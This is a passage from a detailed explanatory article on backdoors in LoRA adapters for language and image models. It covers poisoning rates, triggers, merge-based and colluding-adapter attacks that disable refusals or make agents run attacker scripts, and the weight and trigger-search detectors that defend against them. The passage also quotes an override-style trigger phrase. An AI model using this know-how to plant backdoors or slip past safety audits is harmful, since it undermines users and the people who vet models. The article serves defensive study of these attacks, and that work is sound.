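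Accidentally setting off a broad trigger such as "per" probably wouldn't expose the attacker, because this classifier should label a harmless message that begins with "per" BENIGN anyway.

### Rank and model size

With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters let through 53% of triggered injections on average, while adapters of rank 16 and 32 let through all of them. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed between 95% and 97% at every rank. Users can't rely on a low rank for protection, because the publisher chooses the rank and can make up for a low one by adding more poisoned examples. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, Dong, Xue and colleagues used rank-8 adapters, and some of their attacks still worked almost every time.

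Fifteen poisoned examples gave 96% success on the 7B Qwen model, against 31% on the 1.5B one. Two sizes of one model don't establish that larger models are easier to attack, however. Dong and colleagues found that the 7B version of LLaMA, Meta's earlier model family, was harder to attack than the 13B and 33B versions, but ChatGLM2, a Chinese model with 6 billion weights, was more vulnerable than any of them. Li and colleagues ran various fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size. Users can infer little more than that a bigger base model offers no protection.

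### Who supplies the trigger

In Lelle's scenario the attacker writes the messages that the adapter screens, and so can type the trigger. An attacker can do the same with a company's public chatbot. Wei, Tang and colleagues trained adapters for this kind of attack in *JailbreakLoRA* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The adapters are useful for several tasks, but the trigger makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, which helps to get it past its refusals. The researchers report a 16.0% improvement in attack success over earlier LoRA attacks and 16.5% better performance on the ordinary tasks. The threat is mainly to companies that serve a model to outsiders, because someone who runs an open model at home and wants it to stop refusing can download an "uncensored" version.

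If the victim writes the input, the attacker needs a trigger that the victim will type anyway. Dong and colleagues backdoored an agent based on LLaMA-33B so that an ordinary request to download and install the code editor VS Code made it fetch and run a script from an address chosen by the attacker. The script was harmless in their experiment. Since users would word the request differently, they had GPT-3.5 rephrase it in 100 ways, and the best version of the adapter produced a working attack 86% of the time. On 100 unrelated commands, it never tried to fetch the script. They trained the adapter on one consumer graphics card.

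A similar attack through an email tool was less successful. Simple poisoning got the attacker's link into at most 63% of the triggered emails, and the method that had worked best for VS Code was ineffective. The researchers suspect that the email tool's longer instructions interfered with the attack.

Dong and colleagues also poisoned a medical adapter for ChatGLM2, using 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000. When a question asked for an effective drug, the model recommended a made-up product more than 92.5% of the time. This design is probably more worrying, because people who ask a medical chatbot about drugs will trigger it constantly and have no obvious way to recognise the attack.

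### Poisoning somebody else's adapter

An attacker can also take a popular adapter, add a backdoor and publish the result as a copy or an improved version. Having the original training data would help the attacker, but publishers often don't release it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 311 adapters and found that only 35 had fully public training data.

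Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor an adapter without its original training data. They had a language model write inputs suited to the adapter's task and recorded the adapter's answers to build a substitute dataset. They used this dataset to train a heavily poisoned adapter, then blended it with the original. To find the parts that mattered most for the normal task, they altered each part slightly and measured how much the answers changed. They kept the blend closest to the original in those parts. They tested the method on six public adapters.

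| What the adapter does | Trigger | What the backdoor does | Attack success | False triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges whether chatbot replies are safe | A fixed sentence | Passes harmful replies as safe | 82% | 7% |
| General conversation | Joe Biden as the topic | Gives hostile, biased answers | 78% | 35% |
| Masks personal details | A fixed sentence | Leaves the details visible | 77% | 18% |
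| Answers medical questions | A basketball player | Recommends a particular brand | 67% | 34% |
| Writes Russian satirical news | A mention of the news agency TASS | Calls the story fake | 94% | 14% |
| Turns questions into database commands | A fixed sentence | Deletes a table | 94% | 26% |

The poisoned adapters performed their normal tasks about as well as the originals. The safety judge's accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.4%, and the conversation adapter's quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.82. The researchers tested PEFTGuard, a detector that inspects adapter weights, on poisoned versions of four adapters, and it flagged none of them.

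The false triggering rates are a serious weakness, however. They measure how often the backdoor activates on inputs without the full trigger, including some that contain part of it. The conversation adapter produced hostile output in about a third of the tests in which the researchers replaced Biden with something else. Users would probably notice and complain, and they would notice even sooner if a database tool deleted tables in response to the wrong requests.

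A backdoor triggered by a topic is hard to spot in the input. Chen and colleagues showed 34 students sets of five inputs, one of which contained a trigger, and asked them to pick the odd one out. When the trigger was a topic, the students did worse than random guessing. But 97% found the trigger that unlocked personal details, a sentence in capital letters asking to see all the masked items. When the researchers replaced that sentence with a suggestion to see the official website, 44% found it, and the attack worked almost as often as before.

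Dong and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler version of the same idea, called FUSION, which adds a heavily poisoned adapter to a clean one without deciding which parts to protect. In their own tests on models derived from LLaMA, it worked between 80% and 100% of the time. When Chen and colleagues adapted FUSION for comparison, using other adapters and much less data, it worked on 21–64% of triggered inputs. Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's. Even so, a gap this large suggests that nobody should expect a published success rate to hold for a different adapter.

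The share of poisoned data needed varied just as much. Chen and colleagues found that less than 10% was too little for every adapter they tested this on, and that between 15% and 30% worked best. Lelle needed less than 5%, possibly because that adapter only had to switch between two labels. However, the safety judge also had two labels and still did best with 15%.

### Image adapters

People who generate images often use LoRA adapters to add a particular object or artistic style to a general model. A popular adapter can have hundreds of thousands of downloads on sharing sites such as Civitai. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MasqLoRA, a backdoor built into such an adapter. With a backdoored car adapter loaded, the model draws a car when the prompt is "a car", but draws a cat, a dog or a plane when the prompt is "a cool car".

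Mislabelling examples alone didn't work here. With 30% of the training data poisoned, an ordinary adapter for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the attacker's object only 5.4% of the time. Lyu and colleagues explain that "a car" and "a cool car" mean almost the same thing to the model, so the clean and poisoned examples pull the adapter's few weights in opposite directions. Mislabelling may have been enough in Lelle's case because the trigger contained a distinctive token that ordinary messages rarely include.

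MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by moving the trigger word's numerical representation towards that of "cat" and away from that of "car" during training. The image-making part of the model then receives input that resembles a request for a cat, which it can already draw. This raised the success rate to 99.8%, and to 99.6% on the larger model SDXL. The quality of normal car pictures hardly changed.

Lyu and colleagues also hid backdoors in adapters for artistic styles, such as oil painting and pixel art. Adding "high-quality" to the request produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images 75–88% of the time, depending on the style and the kind of image. Users often load several adapters at once, so the researchers tried combining up to four backdoored ones. With four, the object backdoors still worked 91.6% of the time, but the success rate of the style backdoors fell to 65.5% and the normal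 images became noticeably worse.

An attacker might choose trigger words as common as "cool" and "high-quality" because many victims will type them. But anyone who tests the adapter properly will type them too, and will easily notice a cat in place of a car. A subtler change, such as adding a company's logo, might go undetected for longer.

### Attempts to find or remove a backdoor

Dong and colleagues designed three defences of their own and tried them on their backdoored adapters.

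One way the researchers tried to detect backdoors was to look for unusual weights. They measured the largest singular value of certain matrices in each adapter, which is the most a matrix can stretch any input. The backdoored adapters clustered together, apart from most of the adapters they had collected from Hugging Face. But a clean adapter they trained with the same settings fell in the same cluster. The measurement reflected how they trained adapters and couldn't be used to identify which ones had a backdoor.

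The researchers also tried to guess the trigger. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what sort of request would set off the backdoor, and had four language models write 600 prompts of that sort. For most of the adapters, the attacker's link or keyword appeared in at most 1% of the answers, about as often as it did for ordinary prompts. The highest rate was 3.7%, or 22 prompts, which all came from one of the four models and resembled the real trigger in meaning. The researchers count this as a failure, which seems slightly harsh, since someone reading the answers might well be alarmed to see the same phishing link 22 times. The researchers also suggest that a search could start from such partial hits and work towards the exact trigger.

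They also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the adapters on clean data, but the triggers still worked most of the time after twice as many training steps as it took to create the adapters. This is probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the rule that responds to it stays close to zero during training and gets almost no correction.

Ordinary use wouldn't reveal the backdoors in these adapters either. Dong and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to compare backdoored and clean models' answers to questions without the trigger, and the volunteers slightly preferred the backdoored models' answers.

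### Whether anyone has found one on a hub

Researchers trained all of these backdoored adapters themselves and tested them under conditions they chose. Most of the models were small or are now several years old.

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker publishing an adapter with a backdoor trained into its weights. When Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face, the company suggested going through the reports on huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They found no backdoored adapters there. They searched only that site, before February 2025, so a later or less public case could exist. The malicious repositories that security companies found on Hugging Face in 2026 relied on harmful code or chat templates.

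The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the scans that flagged those repositories didn't test what the weights do. A well-made backdoor could have been on a hub for years without those scans detecting it.

A better reason to think that such backdoors are rare is that the attackers caught so far mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a machine, which malicious code can deliver as soon as a victim runs it. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger, and the attacker may never learn who is using the adapter. A backdoor is more attractive if the attacker can type the trigger and see whether it worked, as with a spam filter, a content moderation tool or Bruno's injection classifier. The first real cases will probably involve adapters of this kind. The training takes too little compute to deter attackers, since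 Lelle's runs each processed only 3,200 short examples, counting repeats.

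## Adapters that are merged or combined

People often use several adapters at once. If Bruno wants plainly written answers about tenancy law, he can load Ana's adapter together with a stranger's style adapter. Even if each is harmless by itself, he has to find out what they do together. An attacker can also merge a backdoored adapter into a useful one and upload the result.

### Adding the updates

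Merging adds every adapter's correction to the base model's weights:

W′ = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … = W + Σ cᵢBᵢAᵢ

Each cᵢ is the adapter's scale, α/r, multiplied by a strength the user chooses. Merging two rank-16 adapters this way gives each matrix 32 rules, 16 from each.

Some people instead add the matrices first and multiply afterwards, which gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

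Neither publisher trained the last two terms, which apply one adapter's change to inputs that the other adapter was trained to pick out.

The effects of adapters on behaviour may not add, even when their corrections add exactly. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above zero, and a dangerous request scores 5. Two adapters each lower the score by 3. With either adapter alone, the score is 2 and the model refuses. With both, the score is −1 and the model answers. A tester who checked only whether the model refused would have seen no change from either adapter alone. Real models have many such thresholds, and adapters in earlier layers also shift the activations that later layers receive.

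Honest adapters interfere with each other too. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, tested two public adapters for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model alone solved 49.8%. A maths adapter raised this by 2.9 points and a general language adapter lowered it by 13.3, so if the effects simply added up, the merged model would have lost 10.4 points. It lost 5.1. (Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so some of the gap may be chance.)

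They also merged four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B at full strength. The model's maths score fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving every correction raised the maths score to 70.5% but the programming score only to 56.1%. How publishers train adapters also affects how well they merge. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) describes a training method that limits changes to the most sensitive parts of each matrix, which reduced the average loss after merging from 13.8 points to 4.7.

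Merging may also bring back behaviour that a publisher had trained away. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, combined an adapter trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions, and reports that the model started printing its reasoning despite being told not to. But the paper's main figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase, comes from setting the medical adapter's share to 100%, which leaves out the other adapter, so it is poor evidence about merging.

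### One backdoor for many adapters

*LoRATK* describes an attack that exploits merging, which needs no training. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it into task-specific adapters. An attacker could do the same with adapters from a hub and upload the results as new, useful adapters. In May 2025 Hugging Face had 796 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If each merge took one minute, an attacker could backdoor all of them in about 13 hours.

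The researchers tried three kinds of backdoor, which made the model answer dangerous requests, respond with hostility or refuse harmless requests. These are the averages for the simplest of their recommended methods:

| Base model and task | Score with the clean adapter | Score after merging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
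| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense questions | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

The triggers differed between the two models, so the table isn't a fair comparison of Llama with Mistral. Few users would notice a loss of two or three points on commonsense questions, especially since Llama scored only 70.4% on them without an adapter. The programming adapters lost much more. On Mistral, the merged adapter lost over 40% of its score, and its users would probably switch to another one. The phrase "Backdoor everywhere" in the paper's title is therefore an exaggeration.

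The method works largely because the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward matrices, which is also where Lelle found that a backdoor mostly acted. Many task adapters change only the attention matrices, so they don't overlap with the backdoor adapter. When both adapters changed the same matrices on Llama, average attack success on the commonsense tasks was only 55.3%.

An adapter that corrects two of the attention matrices plus the feed-forward ones has a very unusual layout that defenders can look for. Liu and colleagues estimate that a hub could reject all such adapters while affecting fewer than ten legitimate ones. But they also found that an attacker can fill in the missing matrices to make the layout look normal, with almost no loss of attack success on Llama.

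A hub could also look for copying. Where the two adapters don't overlap, the merged file still contains the original publisher's corrections, perhaps rescaled. The hub could compare the product BA for each matrix with those of earlier uploads and tell users when a new adapter contains most of Ana's. Many innocent merges would also match, but users could then choose Ana's original. Copying is harder to detect if someone compresses the merged adapter. *Compress then Merge* (2026) proposes a way to compress several adapters into one small one, and warns that merging can make it harder to trace a model's behaviour to the original providers.

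Users who merge adapters can weaken a backdoor in one of them. The 2024 version of *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) tested a backdoor that made Llama 2 7B mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The backdoor worked 92.5% of the time in a maths adapter, and 80% of the time after that adapter was merged with a clean programming adapter. When the programming adapter had the backdoor instead, merging reduced the success rate from 85% to 55%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test questions. If so, the first drop is only five questions and could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

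The researchers added the matrices before multiplying them, and the extra cross terms may have helped weaken the backdoor. It still worked 55% of the time, so the weakening offers little protection.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

A *LoRATK* adapter contains the whole backdoor, so a good enough test of that one file could find it. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) split the harmful behaviour between two adapters, so that neither would fail a safety test alone. One adapter was for writing in a Shakespearean style and the other was for solving maths problems. With either one loaded alone, the model did better than the base model at that adapter's task and still refused dangerous requests. With both loaded, it stopped refusing them, even without a trigger.

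Ding did this by training the two adapters jointly. Each training step rewarded refusals when either adapter was loaded alone and harmful answers when both were loaded. This is roughly like the example with the internal score of 5, except that training found the right pushes automatically.

Ding used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Models with only one of the adapters often answered none of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With both, Qwen answered 100% according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another, and Llama reached 98.2%. The models refused only 0.4–3.0% of harmless requests in any configuration, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing odd. PEFTGuard classified both Llama adapters as benign.

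The result has several limits. Ding trained the adapters on other requests from AdvBench, and the attack was less successful on HarmBench, a harder set from a different source. The models are small and a couple of years old. The victim also has to load both adapters, so an attacker would have to persuade people to use them together, perhaps by recommending each on the other's model card. When Ding combined either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter, the model stayed about as safe as with the programming adapter alone.

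The attack's success may also depend on the strength of each adapter. Ding's measurements suggest that the attack would survive small changes in strength, but many people halve the corrections when they merge adapters. In the example above, halving both pushes leaves a score of 2, and the model refuses.

A similar attack on full models was less well hidden. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that the changes, once merged, would disable refusals. The merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9–85.4% of AdvBench requests, against 1.9–24.0% for merged pairs of unaltered models. Used alone, the altered Mistral models were about as safe as the originals. The paper describes the other altered models the same way, but one altered Llama 2 model answered 26.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, and one altered Llama 3 model answered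 23.3%, up from 1.0%. Comparing either of these Llama models with its original would have shown that something was wrong.

### How many combinations there are

A hub that wanted to catch pairs like Ding's would have to test adapters together. Only adapters for the same base model matter here, but there can be many of those. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) drew on about 1,000 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone. From 1,000 adapters one can choose 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. If a basic safety test takes ten minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the totals are:

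| Adapters loaded together | Combinations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 days |
| 2 | 499,500 | 9.5 years |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 3,160 years |

Ding calls exhaustive testing intractable, which is right for larger combinations but seems too pessimistic for pairs. Testing all 499,500 pairs would take 83,250 GPU-hours, or about $170,000 at $2 an hour, which a large hub could afford for its most popular base models. Each new adapter would then add 1,000 pairs, or about $330 of testing. Testing all triples would cost about $55 million. These estimates assume one fixed strength per adapter. Trying five strengths for each adapter in a pair would multiply the cost by 25.

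Attackers have little reason to spread the behaviour over many adapters. Ding found that splitting it among four hid it almost no better than splitting it among three, and the more adapters an attack needs, the fewer people will happen to load all of them. A hub with a limited budget could start by checking pairs whose model cards recommend each other, since an attacker needs some way to get users to combine the adapters.

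### Testing the combination in use

If Bruno runs one base model with three particular adapters at fixed strengths, he can test that exact combination instead of half a million pairs. This would work well against Ding's attack, which needs no trigger. If the model answers 98% of harmful requests, the first handful will show it. He has to repeat the test whenever he changes an adapter, a strength or the base model, but for a fixed system this is a modest amount of work.

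Testing combinations is harder for services that switch adapters on request. Programs such as vLLM and LoRA eXchange can swap adapters without restarting the model. If each request uses only one adapter, the operator needs only one test per adapter. But if customers can combine any of 20 adapters, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible selections. The operator could reasonably limit customers to two at a time, which leaves 20 single adapters and 190 pairs, or 35 hours of testing at ten minutes each. Or the service could test each new combination the first time a customer requests it and make that customer wait ten minutes.

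Testing the right combination still won't reveal a backdoor if the tester doesn't know the trigger. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present. Once someone merges it with other models derived from the same base, the trigger makes the merged model comply. The attacker controls only one of the models and doesn't need to know what the victim will merge it with.

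The researchers used simulated merges to train the model so that its refusals were close to failing and a real merge would make them fail. They worked with full models, but merging adds up the changes in the same way for adapters. They recommend safety audits before and after merging. A tester auditing this model before merging would find nothing, even if they knew the trigger, and after merging would find the problem only if they knew or guessed the trigger.

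### Why adapters can't declare their conflicts

Software packages can also break when people combine them, and package registries have a partial solution. Suppose one package works only with version 1 of a library and another needs version 2. Both publishers declare these requirements, so the installer doesn't need to test the packages together. It either finds a set of versions that meet all the requirements or stops with an error before anything runs.

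An adapter's configuration has no field for conflicts with other adapters. Adding one would be easy, but publishers wouldn't know what to write in it. Software developers can often predict conflicts because packages interact through named functions. If version 2 of a library removes a function that a program calls, the program is incompatible with that version. Adapters interact through the model's activations, to a degree that depends on the strengths the user picks, so a publisher would have to test their adapter with each of the others. A malicious publisher would leave the field blank, though malicious software publishers can lie about conflicts too.

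Publishers can declare an adapter's base model as a dependency, but many do it badly. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters for a matching base model and a correction large enough to have an effect. Only 7.5% passed. The check compares base-model names exactly, so it may reject adapters whose publishers used an identical copy of the model from another account. But some failures were real. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had a configuration naming Llama 3, and including it in a four-adapter merge increased the loss on maths problems from 9.2 points to 21.7. Another was a 160 MB "code" adapter that changed almost nothing.

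Researchers are working on substitutes for declared conflicts. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) tries to forecast which adapters will combine well. It warns that merging can dilute safety behaviour and that a poor forecast does not justify dropping a safety adapter without telling anyone. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes adapters that publishers train to work badly after merging. This could hinder attackers trying to merge a backdoor into a popular adapter, but it would also frustrate honest users.

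Declaring which combinations someone has tested would be more practical. An independent tester's signed result would then have to list the hashes of the base model and every adapter, and the strengths used.

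## Detecting a backdoored adapter

Someone who wants to check an adapter for a backdoor usually has the adapter and its base model, but not the training data or the trigger. They can look for unusual patterns in the weights, run the adapter on messages that contain likely triggers, or use a language model trained to describe what an adapter has learned.

PEFTGuard (2024) was an early attempt to detect backdoors from an adapter's weights. It trained a classifier on clean and backdoored adapters to label new ones. The classifier later missed every harmful adapter that Chen and colleagues or Ding tried it on. Such a classifier learns from the backdoors in its training set and may not recognise other kinds. Most later detectors look for simpler signs that might be common to more backdoors.

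### A standard form for the weights

A detector that reads A and B directly is at a disadvantage because infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same correction BA. Singular value decomposition solves this by rewriting the correction as a list of at most r rules, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Apart from signs and ties between equal strengths, each correction has only one such list, however the publisher stored it.

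A computer can find this list without multiplying out the full matrix. It writes B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B have length 1 and are at right angles, and R_B is only r × r. It does the same for A turned on its side, which gives Q_A and R_A. Then

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

and the small matrix in brackets has the same strengths as the whole correction. For a rank-16 adapter it is 16 × 16. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) found that this shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds per matrix, against 73 for the direct method.

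Han and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about adapters from the resulting rules. They measured some of the results by AUC (area under the curve). For a backdoor detector, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

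On image adapters trained on photographs of celebrities, W2T predicted features of the faces in the training data with an AUC of 0.90. Ordinary networks that read A and B directly scored 0.49–0.61. On adapters trained on texts expressing different emotions, W2T's AUC was only 0.61. Removing the standard form hurt performance on the celebrity adapters more than removing any other part of the method. The researchers didn't test W2T on backdoors, but the standard form takes almost no compute, and any detector that reads weights should probably use it.

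### Five measurements per matrix

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor detector on the same decomposition in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They reasoned that a backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, so a single rule might dominate the correction. Their detector takes five measurements of each correction. The table compares two invented rank-4 corrections, one with a dominant rule and one without.

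| Measurement | Strengths 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Strengths 3, 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest strength, σ₁ | 8 | 3 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm), √(Σσᵢ²) | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Concentration, σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσᵢ | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| Kurtosis of the entries of BA | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

Low entropy means the strength is spread unevenly over the rules. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest.

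The detector measures the corrections to the four matrices of one attention block (called q, k, v and o), which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights separately for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. They then tested each version on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and all three versions classified every adapter correctly.

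The attacker's chosen response, a word like "HACKED", was sometimes visible in the adapter's weights. For the Llama adapters, the researchers took the output direction of the strongest rule in one matrix and listed the 20 tokens it pushed the model towards most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first "HACK" token ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the list.

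The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the test adapters closely resembled the ones used for fitting. The backdoored ones had the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from the same datasets. The benchmark adapters also seem to have changed only one layer, while most real adapters change many. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate (the share of clean adapters wrongly flagged). A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag none of the 50 about 8% of the time.

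Concentration was the most useful measurement for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Anyone using the method on another base model therefore has to train new clean and poisoned adapters and refit the detector.

### The spread of matrix sizes

Lelle's weight detector scores each adapter with a single number. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter corrects, Lelle divided the overall size of BA by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the size of a typical entry. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

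On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this calculation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. The clean ones scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and requires no guess about the trigger.

This result is hard to reconcile with the previous one. Lelle found that measures of concentration were little better than chance, while norms worked very well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the least useful of their five measurements. The two projects used different tasks, triggers and layers, so both findings may be correct. If they are, neither measurement is a general sign of a backdoor.

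The statistic may rise whenever the training data includes a few examples that don't fit the rest, whether or not they produce a working backdoor. Lelle's adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.101 and 1.113, even though their backdoors didn't work. Adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked about a third of the time, averaged only 1.079. Catching a failed attack would still be useful because it reveals something about the publisher. But honest datasets contain odd examples too, and Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the same dataset without adding any.

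### How well Lelle's detectors carry over

Lelle repeated the experiment on other base models. The table also includes a test of the adapters' outputs, explained below.

| Base model | AUC of the weight statistic | Adapters compared | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | Caught all 30, passed all 4 clean |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | Caught all 6 it was tried on, passed 1 clean |
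| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 3 clean, 3 poisoned | Caught all 3, passed 1 clean |

On the 7B model, the poisoned adapter scored higher than the clean one in 49 of the 76 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.65. Lelle traced the failure to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), whether or not they were poisoned. Those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning changed the score much less than the seed did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the 7B adapters, and the best had an AUC of only 0.70. With its threshold set to pass all four clean adapters, it caught 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

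On Llama, several other statistics did separate the clean adapters from the poisoned ones, including the average size of the corrections. Lelle acknowledges that this is weak evidence. With three adapters on each side, a useless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so someone who tries 19 statistics should expect one or two to do so by chance.

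Thresholds also don't carry over between ranks. Lelle set the threshold at 1.052, the highest score of any clean rank-16 adapter. That threshold would have missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter, since they all scored below 0.86, and flagged every rank-32 adapter, since even the clean ones scored above 1.25. The statistic did separate poisoned from clean adapters in Lelle's small groups at ranks 8 and 32, so a hub could read each adapter's rank from its configuration and use a separate threshold for each rank.

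But the sizes of the corrections also depend on the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of data, none of which are recorded in an adapter's configuration. The highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one were only 1% apart, and clean adapters from hundreds of publishers would surely vary by much more than that.

### Trying likely triggers

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of messages that the adapter should label INJECTION, and records the share that the adapter labels BENIGN instead. If r_p is this share for phrase p, the detector calculates two statistics:

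mean attack rate = the average of r_p over all the phrases

outlier gap = the largest r_p − the mean attack rate

The outlier gap, which is the difference between the highest and the average attack rate across phrases, is suited to detecting narrow backdoors. An adapter with 20 poisoned examples let through 53% of injections after the most effective phrase but only 9% on average, a gap of 44 points. The average attack rate helps detect broad backdoors, which respond to many phrases. An adapter with 50 poisoned examples let through 32% of injections on average. A clean adapter let through at most 2% after any phrase and almost none on average.

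Lelle then removed phrases from the list to see how much the detector depended on guessing the trigger. Without the exact trigger but with other RFC references, it caught all 30 poisoned adapters. Without any RFC references, the outlier gap caught 25 and the mean attack rate caught 26. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable anyway. The weight statistic caught all the adapters that were missed, so using both detectors would make sense on this base model.

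The thresholds from the 1.5B model also worked on the other two base models, which is an advantage over the weight statistic, although Lelle checked them on only one clean adapter per model. The success on Llama was partly luck, because its backdoor responded to "per" and many of the test phrases began with that word.

The detector did much worse with Lelle's other trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the list contained nothing similar, the three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean adapter had 2.9. The mean attack rate worked a little better, with two of the three poisoned adapters above the threshold and one right on it.

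The same clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points on the full list of phrases, above the 2.5-point threshold that had produced no false alarms before. Lelle doesn't discuss this. A clean adapter exceeds the threshold if it misses just two of 60 injections after any one phrase, and a longer list gives it more chances to do so. A 10-point threshold would make false alarms less likely, but it would miss about a fifth of the poisoned adapters when they are tested on the original list without the exact trigger.

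This method also requires the tester to know which outputs would be wrong. That is easy for Bruno's injection classifier, because an attacker would want injections labelled BENIGN. For an adapter that summarises tenancy agreements, the tester would have to decide which of thousands of possible changes to a summary would count as an attack.

### Searching for the trigger

A detector could search for the trigger instead of using a fixed list of phrases. Lelle briefly tried this on three clean and three poisoned adapters, with a program that started from 64 random six-token phrases and improved the most promising ones by changing one token at a time. It separated the two groups perfectly. Lelle also tried STRIP, an older method that adds harmless text to an input and treats unusually stable answers as a sign of a backdoor. It got an AUC of 0, meaning every clean adapter looked more suspicious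 than every poisoned one. The clean adapters kept answering INJECTION whatever text Lelle added, while the poisoned adapters' answers changed. A method that works on one kind of model can therefore give reversed results on another.

Microsoft researchers described a more ambitious search in February 2026. Their scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and collects phrases from them as possible triggers. It then tests these phrases for two signatures of a backdoor. When the trigger is present, some of the model's attention falls mostly on the trigger rather than the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. The researchers also found that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, which makes the search easier and agrees with Lelle's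 results.

Users can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim. But it works best when the backdoor produces similar responses each time, so it might miss an adapter that gives a different wrong answer to each question. A classifier may also leak less of its training data if the publisher trained it only to output labels, and not to generate the messages that contained the trigger.

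### Training a model to describe an adapter

The detectors above output a score, which doesn't explain what is wrong with an adapter. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get an explanation in plain English. Their method, described in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, is called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It works like this:

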